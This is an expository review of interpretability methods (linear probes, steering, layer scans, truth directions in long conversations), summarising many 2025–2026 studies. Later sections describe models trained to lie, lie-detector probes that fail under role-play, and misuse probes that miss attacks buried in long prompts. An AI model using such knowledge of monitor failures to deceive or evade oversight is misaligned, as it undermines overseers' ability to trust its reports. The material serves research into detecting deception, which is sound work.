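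The researchers also used their analysis to build better probes. For each concept and layer, they trained a linear probe that could use only the 128 directions with the highest capacity. The median improvement in steering ranged from 17 per cent in Llama to 118 per cent in Gemma, while median classification accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. The ordinary probes had evidently relied partly on information that helped with classification but had little influence on the output. The new probes often steered about as well as a difference in means, so that simpler method already avoids much of the problem.

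This approach measures a concept by the words that express it, which limits its use for studying self-correction. For correction, these would be words such as "Wait" and "Actually", but a model might detect an error and change its next calculation, or become less certain, without using any of them. The effect on these words would then be close to zero, even though the model had used the information. Shafran and Geva extend the formula to later tokens by adding up the effects at each position, which helps when the words come late but would still miss corrections made without them.

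### Where a concept reads best and where it steers best

Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this practice on emotions in three models that accept text, sound and images. They trained probes to recognise emotions at every layer. They also added emotion directions at one layer at a time and used a separate classifier to score how strongly the resulting text expressed the emotion. Layers in the table are numbered from 0.

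| Model | Number of layers | Reads best | Steers best | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

The best layer for reading and the best layer for steering were seven to ten layers apart in all three models. The researchers had decided in advance that a gap of at least five layers would count as a mismatch, as would a correlation below 0.30 between reading accuracy and steering effect. Every model met the gap criterion, but none met the correlation criterion, so layers where reading was more accurate also tended to be somewhat better for steering.

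The headline figure in this work is a 26-fold difference in steering Qwen towards joy, but the two conditions differ in the number of layers steered as well as their location. Adding the direction at four middle and later layers raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.549, while adding it at layer 27 alone raised it by 0.021, about the same as a random direction. In a fairer comparison of single layers, steering at layer 18 raised the probability by 0.152, about seven times the effect at layer 27, though the 95 per cent confidence interval for layer 18, from −0.004 to 0.313, just includes zero. A larger set of runs gave 0.194 at layer 18, which makes a real effect there more likely. The layer with the largest effect is also uncertain, since it moved from layer 20 to layer 18 when the researchers steered less strongly.

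Layer 27 is also the last layer of Qwen. Nothing added after it can pass through further layers or influence other positions through attention, so weak steering there is unsurprising. Qwen's reading peak comes from probes trained to recognise emotions in sound or images and then tested on text, so an ordinary text probe might peak elsewhere. Phi-4 provides clearer evidence of a mismatch between the best layers for reading and steering, since six layers follow its best reading layer. MiniCPM provides the weakest evidence, because steering four of its layers together towards joy had no clear effect, so identifying its best steering layer means little.

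Wang and colleagues suggest that steering works best after the model has represented the emotion but before it has selected a word. In a typical case in Qwen, the emotion's name first appeared among the logit lens's 50 most likely tokens at layer 23, a few layers after steering was most effective. Their formula for this idea multiplies reading accuracy above a threshold by the number of remaining layers. With two adjustable numbers for each model, it matched the steering peak for Qwen but missed it by one layer for Phi-4 and by nine for MiniCPM. Because the researchers could adjust two numbers to fit a single peak, the successes only weakly support the formula, and the failure is strong evidence against it.

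Diffusion language models offer a better test of this explanation. They start with hidden tokens and fill them in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (*Steering Without Breaking*, 2026) compared two such models, MDLM and SEDD, which have the same 12-layer architecture and training data but different training objectives. They steered sentiment at three neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the share of positive texts changed between the two extremes of steering strength.

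In MDLM, a sentiment probe was most accurate at layers 8 to 11, but steering worked best at earlier layers. Steering at layers 5 to 7 changed the share of positive texts by 74.2 percentage points, compared with 59.8 points at layers 9 to 11. In SEDD, later layers were better for both probing and steering. Steering changed the share by 90.8 points at layers 8 to 10 but only 38.8 points at layers 5 to 7.

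Zhou and colleagues explain the MDLM result by the number of layers left to amplify a change. But SEDD has as many layers and shows the opposite pattern, so this can't be the whole explanation. They attribute the difference between the models to the training objective, which is plausible but rests on one model for each objective. The mismatch in MDLM is also less striking than it seems, because reading accuracy hardly varied. It was 82.7 per cent at layer 5 and 84.7 per cent at its peak in layer 8. When accuracy differs so slightly between layers, we can infer little from which layer scored highest, including where to steer.

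A change made at one layer can also fade before it reaches the output. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and rate, after each sentence, how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Linear probes at layer 9 predicted these ratings well, but adding a probe's weights to the activations at a single layer did not change them. Probes at later layers detected the added happiness, but it disappeared within a few layers. It lasted to the end only when the researchers steered several successive layers at once. Adding a difference-in-means vector did change the ratings, even at a single layer.

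Bigelow and colleagues conclude that later layers corrected the intervention. They may be right, but the added vector could also still be present and no longer represent happiness. It stays in the residual stream's sum until something cancels it, but the probe at each later layer measures along its own direction, and the direction that represents happiness may change from layer to layer. Tracking the score along the original direction would help distinguish the two explanations. In either case, the probe read the ratings well at a layer where its direction could not change them.

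### Concepts that do not affect the next word

The strongest evidence that a concept can be read from a model without explaining its output comes from *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026). Its example is a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and continues "The platform". The model may sensibly predict "removed" as the next word. It may also represent the message as toxic, but an explanation of why it predicted "removed" need not mention that.

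Palit and colleagues replaced each MLP in the model with an approximation made of many simple features, only a few of which are active at once. This let them trace which features contributed to any chosen number. Researchers usually trace the logit of the next token. Palit and colleagues also traced the score of a difference-in-means probe, measured at the layer where the average score rises most steeply. This gave them two sets of features for every prompt, one that contributed to the probe score and one that contributed to the token's logit. Some features belonged to both sets.

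They removed the features that were only in the probe's set and, separately, those that were only in the token's set. The table shows the average probe score in Gemma-2-2B and, in brackets, how often the most likely next token changed.

| Concept | Original score | Without probe-only features | Without token-only features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) |
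| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) |

For toxicity, removing the probe-only features cut the score by 60 per cent without changing any predicted tokens, while removing the token-only features changed every token but barely changed the score. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. When one kind of brain damage impairs only one ability and another kind impairs only a second, they argue that the two abilities are separate. A single dissociation would be weaker evidence, because the next token might be harder to change than the score.

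Truthfulness fits the pattern less well. Removing its probe-only features lowered the score by only 29 per cent and changed a quarter of the tokens, while removing the features that belonged to both sets lowered the score by 93 per cent and changed 67 per cent of the tokens. The model's representation of truth therefore seems to overlap considerably with the features that determine its next word.

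The reasoning result is hard to interpret. Every test prompt scored below zero on the reasoning probe, and removing the features behind the score raised it. The researchers take this as the same dissociation with the sign reversed. But treating those features as the source of a reasoning representation is at least odd when no prompt scored positive.

The experiment gave similar results for toxicity in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, but the truthfulness test failed there because the probe was only 55.2 per cent accurate. Removing the roughly 11 features specific to that probe had no measurable effect on its score. With so little signal to remove, the result neither supports nor contradicts a dissociation. For sentiment in the same model, removing the probe-only features moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40. Palit and colleagues describe this as a reduction in the score's size, but the score ended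 much further from zero than it began.

The design also makes a dissociation easier to find. The probe-only features are defined as those that mattered for the score but not enough for the token to enter its set, so it would be surprising if removing them had changed many tokens. The experiment confirms that such features exist and that the tracing identifies them correctly. It does not show that the model has separate mechanisms for recognising toxicity and choosing words, because about 166 features contributed to both. Removing these lowered the toxicity score by 66 points and changed 38 per cent of the tokens. A useful control would be to remove an equal number of random features and measure how often the token changes, since deleting several hundred active features might disrupt any prediction.

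The result supports the causal view because it shows that a layer scan can produce a high score that rests on identifiable computations, even when much of what produces the score has no effect on the model's choice of word. But the test covered only the most likely next token, and an intervention can locate only the uses of a concept that affect the behaviour being measured. For example, recognising that a message is toxic might not affect whether the model chooses the word "removed", but it might still affect whether the model agrees, three sentences later, to write a similar message.

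### The limits of intervention

Steering shows what a direction can do, which may differ from what it does when nobody intervenes. An extreme example is the unembedding matrix's row for the token "Wait". Adding enough of that row to the final activation will make almost any language model write "Wait", even one that never corrects itself. A test that counted corrections by their opening word would then wrongly indicate that the direction causes self-correction.

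A direction can even pass both reading and steering tests for unrelated reasons. Suppose activations have two coordinates. True statements give $(1,0)$ and false ones $(-1,0)$, but the output depends only on the second coordinate, which is normally zero. The direction $(1,1)$ separates true from false statements perfectly because of its first coordinate and steers the output because of its second, even though the model doesn't use the difference between true and false statements.

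Removing the component along $(1,1)$ would not expose the mistake. It turns $(1,0)$ into $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(-1,0)$ into $(-0.5,0.5)$. The second coordinate now differs between true and false statements, so the output changes, as it would if the model had been using the direction. A difference in means would avoid the problem in this example because it would give $(1,0)$, which has no effect on the output. The risk is greatest when researchers search for a direction that steers well and then treat its success as evidence that the model uses it.

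Patching reduces the problem because it inserts activations that the model itself produced in another run. Replacing the whole activation $(1,0)$ with $(-1,0)$ would correctly show no effect. But a whole activation contains everything that differs between the two runs, so patching is better at finding a place in the network than at identifying the concept there.

Interventions also have side effects. When Wang and colleagues steered Qwen towards joy at four layers, the model remained fluent, but its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly a model predicts what comes next, rose from 5.62 to 8.39. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering towards sadness also increased ratings of anger and reduced those of happiness. The side effects were larger for emotions that the model treated as similar. An expected change in behaviour is therefore only modest evidence that a direction represents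 one emotion and not a broader quality such as unpleasantness.

A failed intervention is harder still to interpret. If removing a direction at layer 20 leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, the model may not use that direction, later layers may have rebuilt the signal from information elsewhere in the residual stream or at earlier tokens, or another component may have taken over its function. The fading that Bigelow and colleagues observed may be a related process, although they added a signal rather than removing one. Researchers can check for compensation by measuring the concept again a few layers after the ablation, or by removing it from many layers at once. Removing it from many layers makes compensation less likely but also does more damage to the rest of the computation, so a loss of the behaviour is weaker evidence that the model depended on that direction.

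## Whether the peak layer is where a concept forms

If the correction scores for the pens answer peak at layer 20, that does not necessarily show that layer 20 is where the model works out that it has made a mistake. Treating the peak as the place where a concept forms is probably the most common way to read a layer scan, and published studies draw similar conclusions. Manek compared the layers at which evaluation awareness had its highest AUROC in 11 models. In Qwen 2.5, the peak came 96 to 97 per cent of the way through the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but only 2 to 3 per cent of the way through those with 14 and 32 billion. Manek suggests that small models rely on surface cues that become linearly separable only after much processing, while large ones represent the distinction more abstractly and make it available early.

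The early peaks may simply reflect which words the prompts contain. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so its peak is at the first of them. Manek describes reading each activation before the layer runs, which would put the peak in the embeddings, before attention has combined information from different tokens. Manek then averages the scores over the tokens of a prompt, so the result depends only on which tokens the prompt contains and how often each appears. Noël found that word counts alone separate these test prompts almost perfectly, so a peak in the embeddings is poor evidence of an abstract representation.

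Late peaks are ambiguous too. Manek points out that the model may compute the distinction late, or may represent it earlier in a form that a linear direction cannot detect. An earlier layer may also have written the signal, and later layers left it in place.

### Level and contribution

Let $c_k = a_k + m_k$ be everything that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. Along one fixed direction $\hat v$, the score after layer $\ell$ is

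$$s_\ell = \hat v^\top h_\ell = \hat v^\top h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \hat v^\top c_k.$$

The score at a layer is the total written along the direction up to that layer. Layer $\ell$ contributes $\hat v^\top c_\ell$ to this total. The score peaks just before the contributions turn negative, which may be many layers after the largest one.

The following invented example has five layers and two texts, one with the concept and one without it. Both texts start with a score of zero.

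| Layer | Added, with concept | Score, with concept | Added, without concept | Score, without concept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | −3 | 7 | −3 | 2 | 5 |

The first text's score is highest at layer 4, so a heat map of that text alone would be brightest there. But layer 2 makes the largest contribution, and it is the only layer that adds different amounts to the two texts' scores. Layers 3 and 4 raise both scores equally, so what they add is unrelated to the concept.

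Even the layer with the largest contribution may not be where the model computes a result, because attention can copy the result from an earlier token. Suppose the model detects the error at "92" in layer 12, and attention copies this information to the full stop in layer 18. The largest contribution at the full stop then comes from layer 18.

### Changing directions and growing activations

The sum above holds only if the direction is the same at every layer. If each layer has its own direction, the score also depends on how the direction changes between layers. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), a study of mathematical concepts, found a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.90 between a concept's directions at adjacent layers. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.89 differ by a vector of length $\sqrt{2(1-0.89)} \approx 0.47$. For an activation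 of length 100, the change in direction alone could move the score by up to 47, even if the layer added nothing.

Directions can also change faster than this. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), most steering directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with their counterparts two layers away. At eight layers away, the similarity was close to that of random directions.

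Such drift does not necessarily mean that the model is working on the concept. In the study of mathematical concepts, pseudo-concepts used as controls drifted at the same rate. The researchers also used three quarters of the concepts to fit a single rotation-like map between two layers. For the remaining quarter, the directions the map predicted four layers away had a cosine of 0.79 to 0.91 with the actual directions, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for the unchanged directions. Much of the drift therefore seems to be a transformation that all the concepts share. However, the study used the same texts at every layer, so shared sampling noise may have made the map look more accurate than it is. Such a map might let researchers follow a direction through the network without refitting it at each layer.

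Activations also get longer in later layers, which can make a peak in raw scores misleading. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which studies how traits pass from one model to another through training, reports an average projection that rises from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156.2 at layer 27 of 28. Most of this increase comes from the longer activations. As a fraction of the average activation length, the projection is 0.19 at layer 8, 0.33 at layer 14 and 0.42 at both layer 16 and layer 24. The trait seems to emerge near the end when measured by raw projection, but it seems fully present just after the middle when measured relative to activation length.

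This problem remains when we measure what each layer adds to the score instead of the score itself. Suppose the score stays at 0.4 of the activation's length while the length grows from 100 to 110 to 121. The raw score rises from 40 to 44 to 48.4, so the two layers added 4 and 4.4 along the direction. But each later layer normalises its input, and the normalised signal is no stronger than before. Dividing the score by the length gives the relative strength, but the result is no longer a sum of the layers' contributions, and a layer can lower it just by adding unrelated material.

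Classification accuracy is less sensitive to activation size. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trained probes for grammatical structure on both raw and normalised activations. The best accuracy was almost the same (0.776 and 0.774), and the results differed noticeably only in the deepest layers. However, high accuracy at a layer doesn't show that the concept forms there, because the layer can inherit the information that makes classification easy.

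Some researchers therefore examine what each layer adds. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) trains its probes on the difference between the residual stream before and after a layer, which removes much of what earlier layers wrote. Some of it can remain, because a layer may copy information already in the stream. Layers also differ in how much they write. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that contributions in Llama 3.1 70B, relative to the size of the stream, drop sharply near the middle and stay small until the last few layers. Many directions, including meaningless ones, are therefore likely to receive large relative contributions in the first half of that model.

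### The belief point

Palit and colleagues also object to choosing the layer where a probe is most accurate, because high accuracy may only show that the residual stream has retained information from many layers earlier. They propose using the belief point instead, the layer where the average score of texts with the concept rises most from one layer to the next. They also require the probe's accuracy at that layer to be close to its maximum. They think the model constructs the concept at this layer. The table shows the belief points they found, with layers numbered from 0, and the probe's accuracy at each.

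| Concept | Belief point, Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) | Belief point, Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) | Accuracy, Gemma (%) | Accuracy, Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 14 | 1 | 88.2 | 55.2 |
| Reasoning | 15 | 9 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| Sentiment | 21 | 15 | 80.1 | 63.0 |
| Toxicity | 22 | 14 | 90.0 | 90.9 |

The belief point is an improvement in one respect, since a layer that only carries a signal forward produces no rise, but it still has the scaling problem. For Gemma, Palit and colleagues centre the scores by subtracting the layer 0 score. This shifts the whole curve without changing the size of any step, so growing activations still make late steps larger. The belief points for toxicity and sentiment are in the last fifth of both models, where growing activations would tend to put them. Activation growth can't be the whole explanation for where belief points fall, because the scores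 for reasoning and truthfulness rise most steeply near the middle of Gemma.

A steep rise in the measure may also partly reflect a change in direction, since each layer has its own direction. The definition uses only texts with the concept, so in the five-layer example, a layer that added 10 to both texts' values would become the belief point without distinguishing between the texts.

The individual results also raise doubts. Truthfulness in Llama has its belief point at layer 1, where the probe is barely better than guessing. The accuracy requirement does not exclude this layer because the probe is almost as poor at every other layer. For reasoning in Gemma, the centred score is below zero from layer 6 to layer 14 and recovers at layer 15, so its steepest rise is the end of a dip. Palit and colleagues suggest that combining several facts temporarily pushes the activation towards simple recall,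 but a change in the probe's direction could produce the same curve.

Toxicity in Gemma is the clearest counterexample. Much of the predicted toxicity score depends on two features in layer 0, one that responds to insults about a person's intelligence and one that responds to expletives and slurs. The score shifts by more than 17 points when either is active. The model seems to pick up much of the evidence for toxicity from individual words in its first layer, 22 layers before the belief point. Later layers may strengthen or reorganise this signal, but that would not mean the concept forms there.

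Henry has proposed another alternative, the handoff layer. This is the layer just after a region in which a concept's separation rises to a peak and falls again. Henry's reasoning is that the direction is still rotating at the peak and has settled by the end of the region. The handoff layer gave better results than the peak layer in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept. But when Henry compared it with other layers at a similar depth, it did better in only 53.3 per cent of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. The advantage came from using a later layer, regardless of where the direction settled. Henry also found an average of 2.21 such regions per concept in each model, so the highest peak is often one of several.

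### How far the peak moves when the test items change

A peak layer should at least stay the same when researchers repeat the measurement with a different sample of texts. Noël tested this for Manek's results by repeatedly resampling the test items and finding the best layer each time. The best layer moved across 26 per cent of the network in the median case and 83 per cent in the worst, which would be about 7 and 23 layers in a 28-layer model. Between 1 and 11 different layers ranked best, depending on the case.

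The curve is nearly flat at the top, so sampling noise can determine which layer appears to be the peak. Suppose one layer has a true AUROC of 0.80 and another 0.79, and sampling gives the difference between them a standard deviation of 0.02. The worse layer will then score higher in about 31 per cent of samples. If ten layers are this close, the identity of the top-scoring layer is weak evidence about the model, even when all ten AUROCs are accurate to within a few hundredths. The study of mathematical concepts also found a broad plateau, with no single layer standing out.

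The problem is worse when the signal is weak. The largest Gemma 2 model is important to Manek's claim because its peak comes much earlier than those of the two smaller models. But its best AUROC is only 0.586, and the best of 30 independent layers would be expected to reach about 0.57 without any signal.

Noël concludes that the peak's depth may well change with model size but that this method can't show it. Researchers could instead report how often each layer is the peak across the resamples. The same check would be useful for belief points, because the steepest step is also a maximum chosen from many noisy values.

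### Layers that partly cancel each other

A layer's contribution may also be short-lived. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between what different layers add to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. If each layer built on the last, the values for adjacent layers should be zero or positive. In five of the seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average for adjacent layers was about −0.2, which means that each layer tended to partly cancel what the previous one added. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and did not appear in GPT-2 or Phi. The contributions of layers further apart were mostly at right angles to each other or in similar directions.

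A cosine of −0.2 is large in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where two random vectors typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, but its practical effect is moderate on average. If two successive layers each add a vector of length 10, a cosine of −0.2 between the vectors means that the second removes 2 of the 10 units the first added.

However, the cancellation is uneven. Patrawala and colleagues estimated how a layer responds to small changes along the strongest directions in the previous layer's contribution. For pairs of layers that cancel each other, the responses clustered around −1 and 0.5. A response of −1 means the second layer completely removes an extra unit along that direction, and a response of 0.5 means it adds another half unit. A concept direction with a response of −1 could produce a bright cell at one layer that is gone at the next.

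The second layer responds to the first. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed it, the next layer often wrote in the direction of what was missing, especially early in the network. This is another reason a model may show little damage after an ablation at a single layer.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next uses the context to remove the wrong ones. At the "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might remove all but the right one. This idea fits their results, but they did not test it directly. Whatever the explanation, the total written over several neighbouring layers is a safer measure of lasting change than one layer's contribution.

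### Fixing a prediction and revising an answer

A different measure of change between layers comes from masked diffusion models, which write by filling in hidden tokens. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, applied the logit lens to every layer of one such model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct. They then compared each layer's top token with the token in the final text. A fix is a prediction that is wrong at one layer and right at the next, and a break is the reverse. If the rates are shares of all the tokens, then

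$$\mathrm{accuracy}_{\ell+1} - \mathrm{accuracy}_\ell = \mathrm{fix}_\ell - \mathrm{break}_\ell.$$

If a layer has 60 of 100 tokens right and the next layer fixes 10 and breaks 4, accuracy rises to 66 per cent. The net gain of 6 doesn't show that 14 predictions switched between right and wrong. In the later layers of LLaDA, the fix rate rose more than the break rate, so these layers fixed more predictions than they broke. Zhong and colleagues show these rates only as curves, based on ten mathematics problems.

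We should expect a net gain, because the final text comes from the last layer's predictions. Early layers may also count as wrong only because the logit lens can't read their activations. Another experiment suggests that no single layer accounts for most of the model's accuracy. The complete model solved 70 per cent of the ten problems, and an average of 60.9 per cent when the researchers removed one layer. Removing the first four layers together reduced accuracy to zero.

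These processes take place before the model has chosen a token, although terms such as "correct" and "fix" make them sound like self-correction. The cancellation that Patrawala and colleagues describe occurs at nearly every token of ordinary text. In Llama 3.1 8B it is especially frequent at numbers and punctuation, so strong cancellation at the full stop before "Wait" would not show that the model had detected an error.

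A fix doesn't necessarily bring the model closer to the truth either, because Zhong and colleagues define the right token as the one in the model's final text. Suppose that, at "make" in the pens example, a middle layer's top prediction is 102 and the next layer's is 92. If the model then writes "92", this counts as a fix, although the prediction changed from the correct answer to a wrong one. Self-correction can begin only after "92" is in the text and the model runs again with that mistake in its input.

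## Whether a direction keeps its meaning as the text grows

A layer scan uses the same direction at every token, usually one found from short texts, even though the context grows as the model writes. Scores at different tokens are comparable only if the direction represents the same concept at token 5,000 as it did in those texts. Lampinen and colleagues tested this for factuality and found that, within one conversation, a direction can stay accurate for some statements and reverse for others.

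### Scoring both answers to a question

Their main model was Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google. They had a language model write yes/no questions and reword each one to reverse the correct answer, so "yes" and "no" were equally likely to be right. Generic questions covered basic science and the model's identity, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Other questions were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences).

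At a chosen point in a conversation, the researchers appended a question, answered once with "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. Because they supplied the answer instead of having the model generate it, they could score both the true and the false answer. They used logistic regression on 90 per cent of the generic questions to find the direction and kept the rest for testing.

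Let $\phi(q,a)$ be the score along this direction for answer $a$ to question $q$, with $a_i^{+}$ the factual answer to question $i$ and $a_i^{-}$ the other one. The margin score is

$$M = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\big].$$

If the factual answer scores 2 and the false answer −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later swap, it adds −3. A negative total means the direction scores false answers higher than true ones overall. If the conversation shifts both scores by the same amount, the shift cancels in the subtraction, so the margin cannot show whether all the scores have drifted up or down.

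### Opposite day

The researchers fitted a direction using questions with no preceding text. They then put a short exchange before the test questions, in which the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model answered two examples incorrectly. The margin on generic questions shrank sharply after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A direction for ethics also reversed. Both results appeared in a second model, Qwen3 14B, though with more noise.

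Gemma's own answers to the general factual questions fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent correct. The direction may therefore have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give in context, which is normally the factual one. To separate expected answers from factual ones, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, labelled by what is actually true. Fitting these labels required a direction along which factual answers scored higher whether or not the model was supposed to give them.

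### Conversations that still reversed the score

The researchers tried the new direction on two longer conversations. In one, which came from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, so they gave it the text as if the replies were its own.

In both cases the margin became negative for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for generic questions. Gemma's own answers followed a similar pattern. The table shows the percentage it got right.

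| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

The correct answers to the consciousness questions are debatable. For example, denying that the model has qualia counts as correct. The margin also reversed on the chakra questions, which have clearer answers. Directions fitted without opposite day in the training data gave similar results.

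The score reversed again when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as they could, so replaying someone else's words did not cause the reversal. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the score switched back and forth with the side Gemma was playing. Stories had much less effect than these conversations. The margins hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after one about a language model that becomes conscious.

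In a further experiment, directly relevant to self-correction, the researchers ended the chakra conversation with an exchange in which the user asks for a review of the earlier replies and the model lists what was wrong with them. The margin on chakra questions rose substantially but stayed below zero. The margin on generic questions fell, although the model still answered 94.8 per cent of them correctly. A scan of a model criticising its own work could therefore show a weaker factuality signal for statements unrelated to the criticism.

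The reversals appeared as soon as factuality became reliably readable, about a third of the way through the network (around layers 24 to 26), and persisted in later layers, so looking at more layers would not have exposed the problem. They were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and largely absent in the 4-billion one. The effect of steering could also change. A direction taken from the token before the answer pushed Gemma towards "yes" with no conversation, but towards "no" after the conversation about chakras. It still worked as expected after the conversation about consciousness.

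These results come from only a few conversations, most of them chosen because a model says strange things in them. They show that a direction can reverse, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### When the statement is far from the last token

A probe can also fail when a conversation gets longer, even without role-play. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 true and false statements on six topics into short conversations in three formats, each ending with the assistant saying something true or false. They made longer versions by adding small talk after that statement. They recorded the activation at the last token in two 8-billion-parameter models and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training data.

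Probes trained on bare statements worked well on the short conversations and poorly on the longer ones. Training on a short conversation instead did not help. The proposed fix ends every training and test text with a fixed phrase asking the model to consider whether the conversation contains truths or lies. This greatly improved transfer to the longer conversations in all three formats but slightly worsened transfer between some of the short ones. A control phrase about counting letters also helped, though less, so part of the gain came from giving every text the same ending.

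This failure is more about where the researchers read the activations than what the direction means. Later small talk cannot alter the activations at the false statement, so scoring every token would give that statement the same score in the short and long versions.

Averaging over a long text also dilutes a brief signal. Kramár and colleagues tested linear misuse probes with thresholds set on short prompts. A probe that averaged over all tokens missed 13.69 per cent of short attacks and 99.13 per cent of attacks in very long prompts, which were mostly code. A probe that took the highest value of a moving average instead missed only 1.73 per cent of the long attacks, so linear directions evidently still responded to the attack, but false alarms on long harmless prompts rose from 0.5 to 13.55 per cent.

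### Three readings of a reversal

Position and averaging can't explain the chakra result, because Lampinen and colleagues always read a single activation at the answer. The direction for factuality may have moved, the model's assessment of the statements may have changed, or the direction may never have measured factuality.

If the direction moved, the model may still distinguish true from false answers, but along a different direction. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured this movement in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before a false completion from the activation before a true one. They did this once with a passage of context and once without, then calculated the angle between the two differences. The differences were nearly perpendicular in early layers, much closer in angle in the middle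 layers, and sometimes further apart again near the end. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the difference more than passages that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradictory passages turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than random or unrelated text.

The angles can overstate how far the direction moved, because each difference comes from a single statement. If two differences share a common part and each also has an unrelated part as long as the common one, the angle between them is 60 degrees even though the common direction hasn't moved. The comparison between kinds of passage is better evidence that context matters. But a general rotation does not fit the chakra result. To reverse a score, the direction would have to turn by more than 90 degrees, which would also have reversed the scores for the generic questions. The direction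 could have turned only for statements about chakras, but then there would be no single factuality direction to scan with.

The second possibility is that the direction still measures what the model treats as true, but the conversation changed what the model treats as true. Gemma's answers about chakras fit this explanation. The scripted argument fits it less well, because a settled change of view should not switch back and forth as the speaker changes. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play over a change of belief.

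In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) provide evidence that role-playing need not reverse a truth score. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin and scored claims that are false today but that the figure would have believed. The model played the characters convincingly, but these claims still scored close to other falsehoods, whether they appeared in the user's message or the model's own.

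Some kinds of training had a larger effect than others. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning a model to imitate a character raised the scores of that character's false beliefs by only 0.05. Fine-tuning that made the model broadly misaligned raised the scores of some falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities, by 0.28. When the researchers challenged each model on false claims it had just made, the misaligned model stood by its claims 56 per cent of the time, compared with 14.2 per cent for the models trained to imitate characters. Such challenges can help show whether a model's assessment of a claim has changed or whether it is only playing a role.

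The third possibility is that the direction measured something that merely coincided with factuality in the training texts. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game in which a model should tell an ally the value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true answer and the required answer are the same, so a probe trained only on those could be reading either. With rivals they are opposites, which means that for any score

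$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{required}} = 1.$$

In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to lie to every rival, a probe fitted on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth at the last layer. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals reached 1.000, so the truth could still be decoded where the first probe's predictions were reversed. However, the prompt states the true bit, so the second probe may only have been detecting a copy of it.

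von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found the same weakness in role-play. They gave models one-line prompts to act as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or one of 13 other characters with false beliefs. In Gemma 3 27B, an honesty direction of the kind Zou and colleagues introduced had an AUROC of 0.982 when the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones a character prompt. When both followed the same character prompt, it fell to 0.201. Asking the model afterwards whether it had lied, as Cooney and colleagues do with one of their probes, did not solve the problem, since that probe fell from 0.962 to 0.595.

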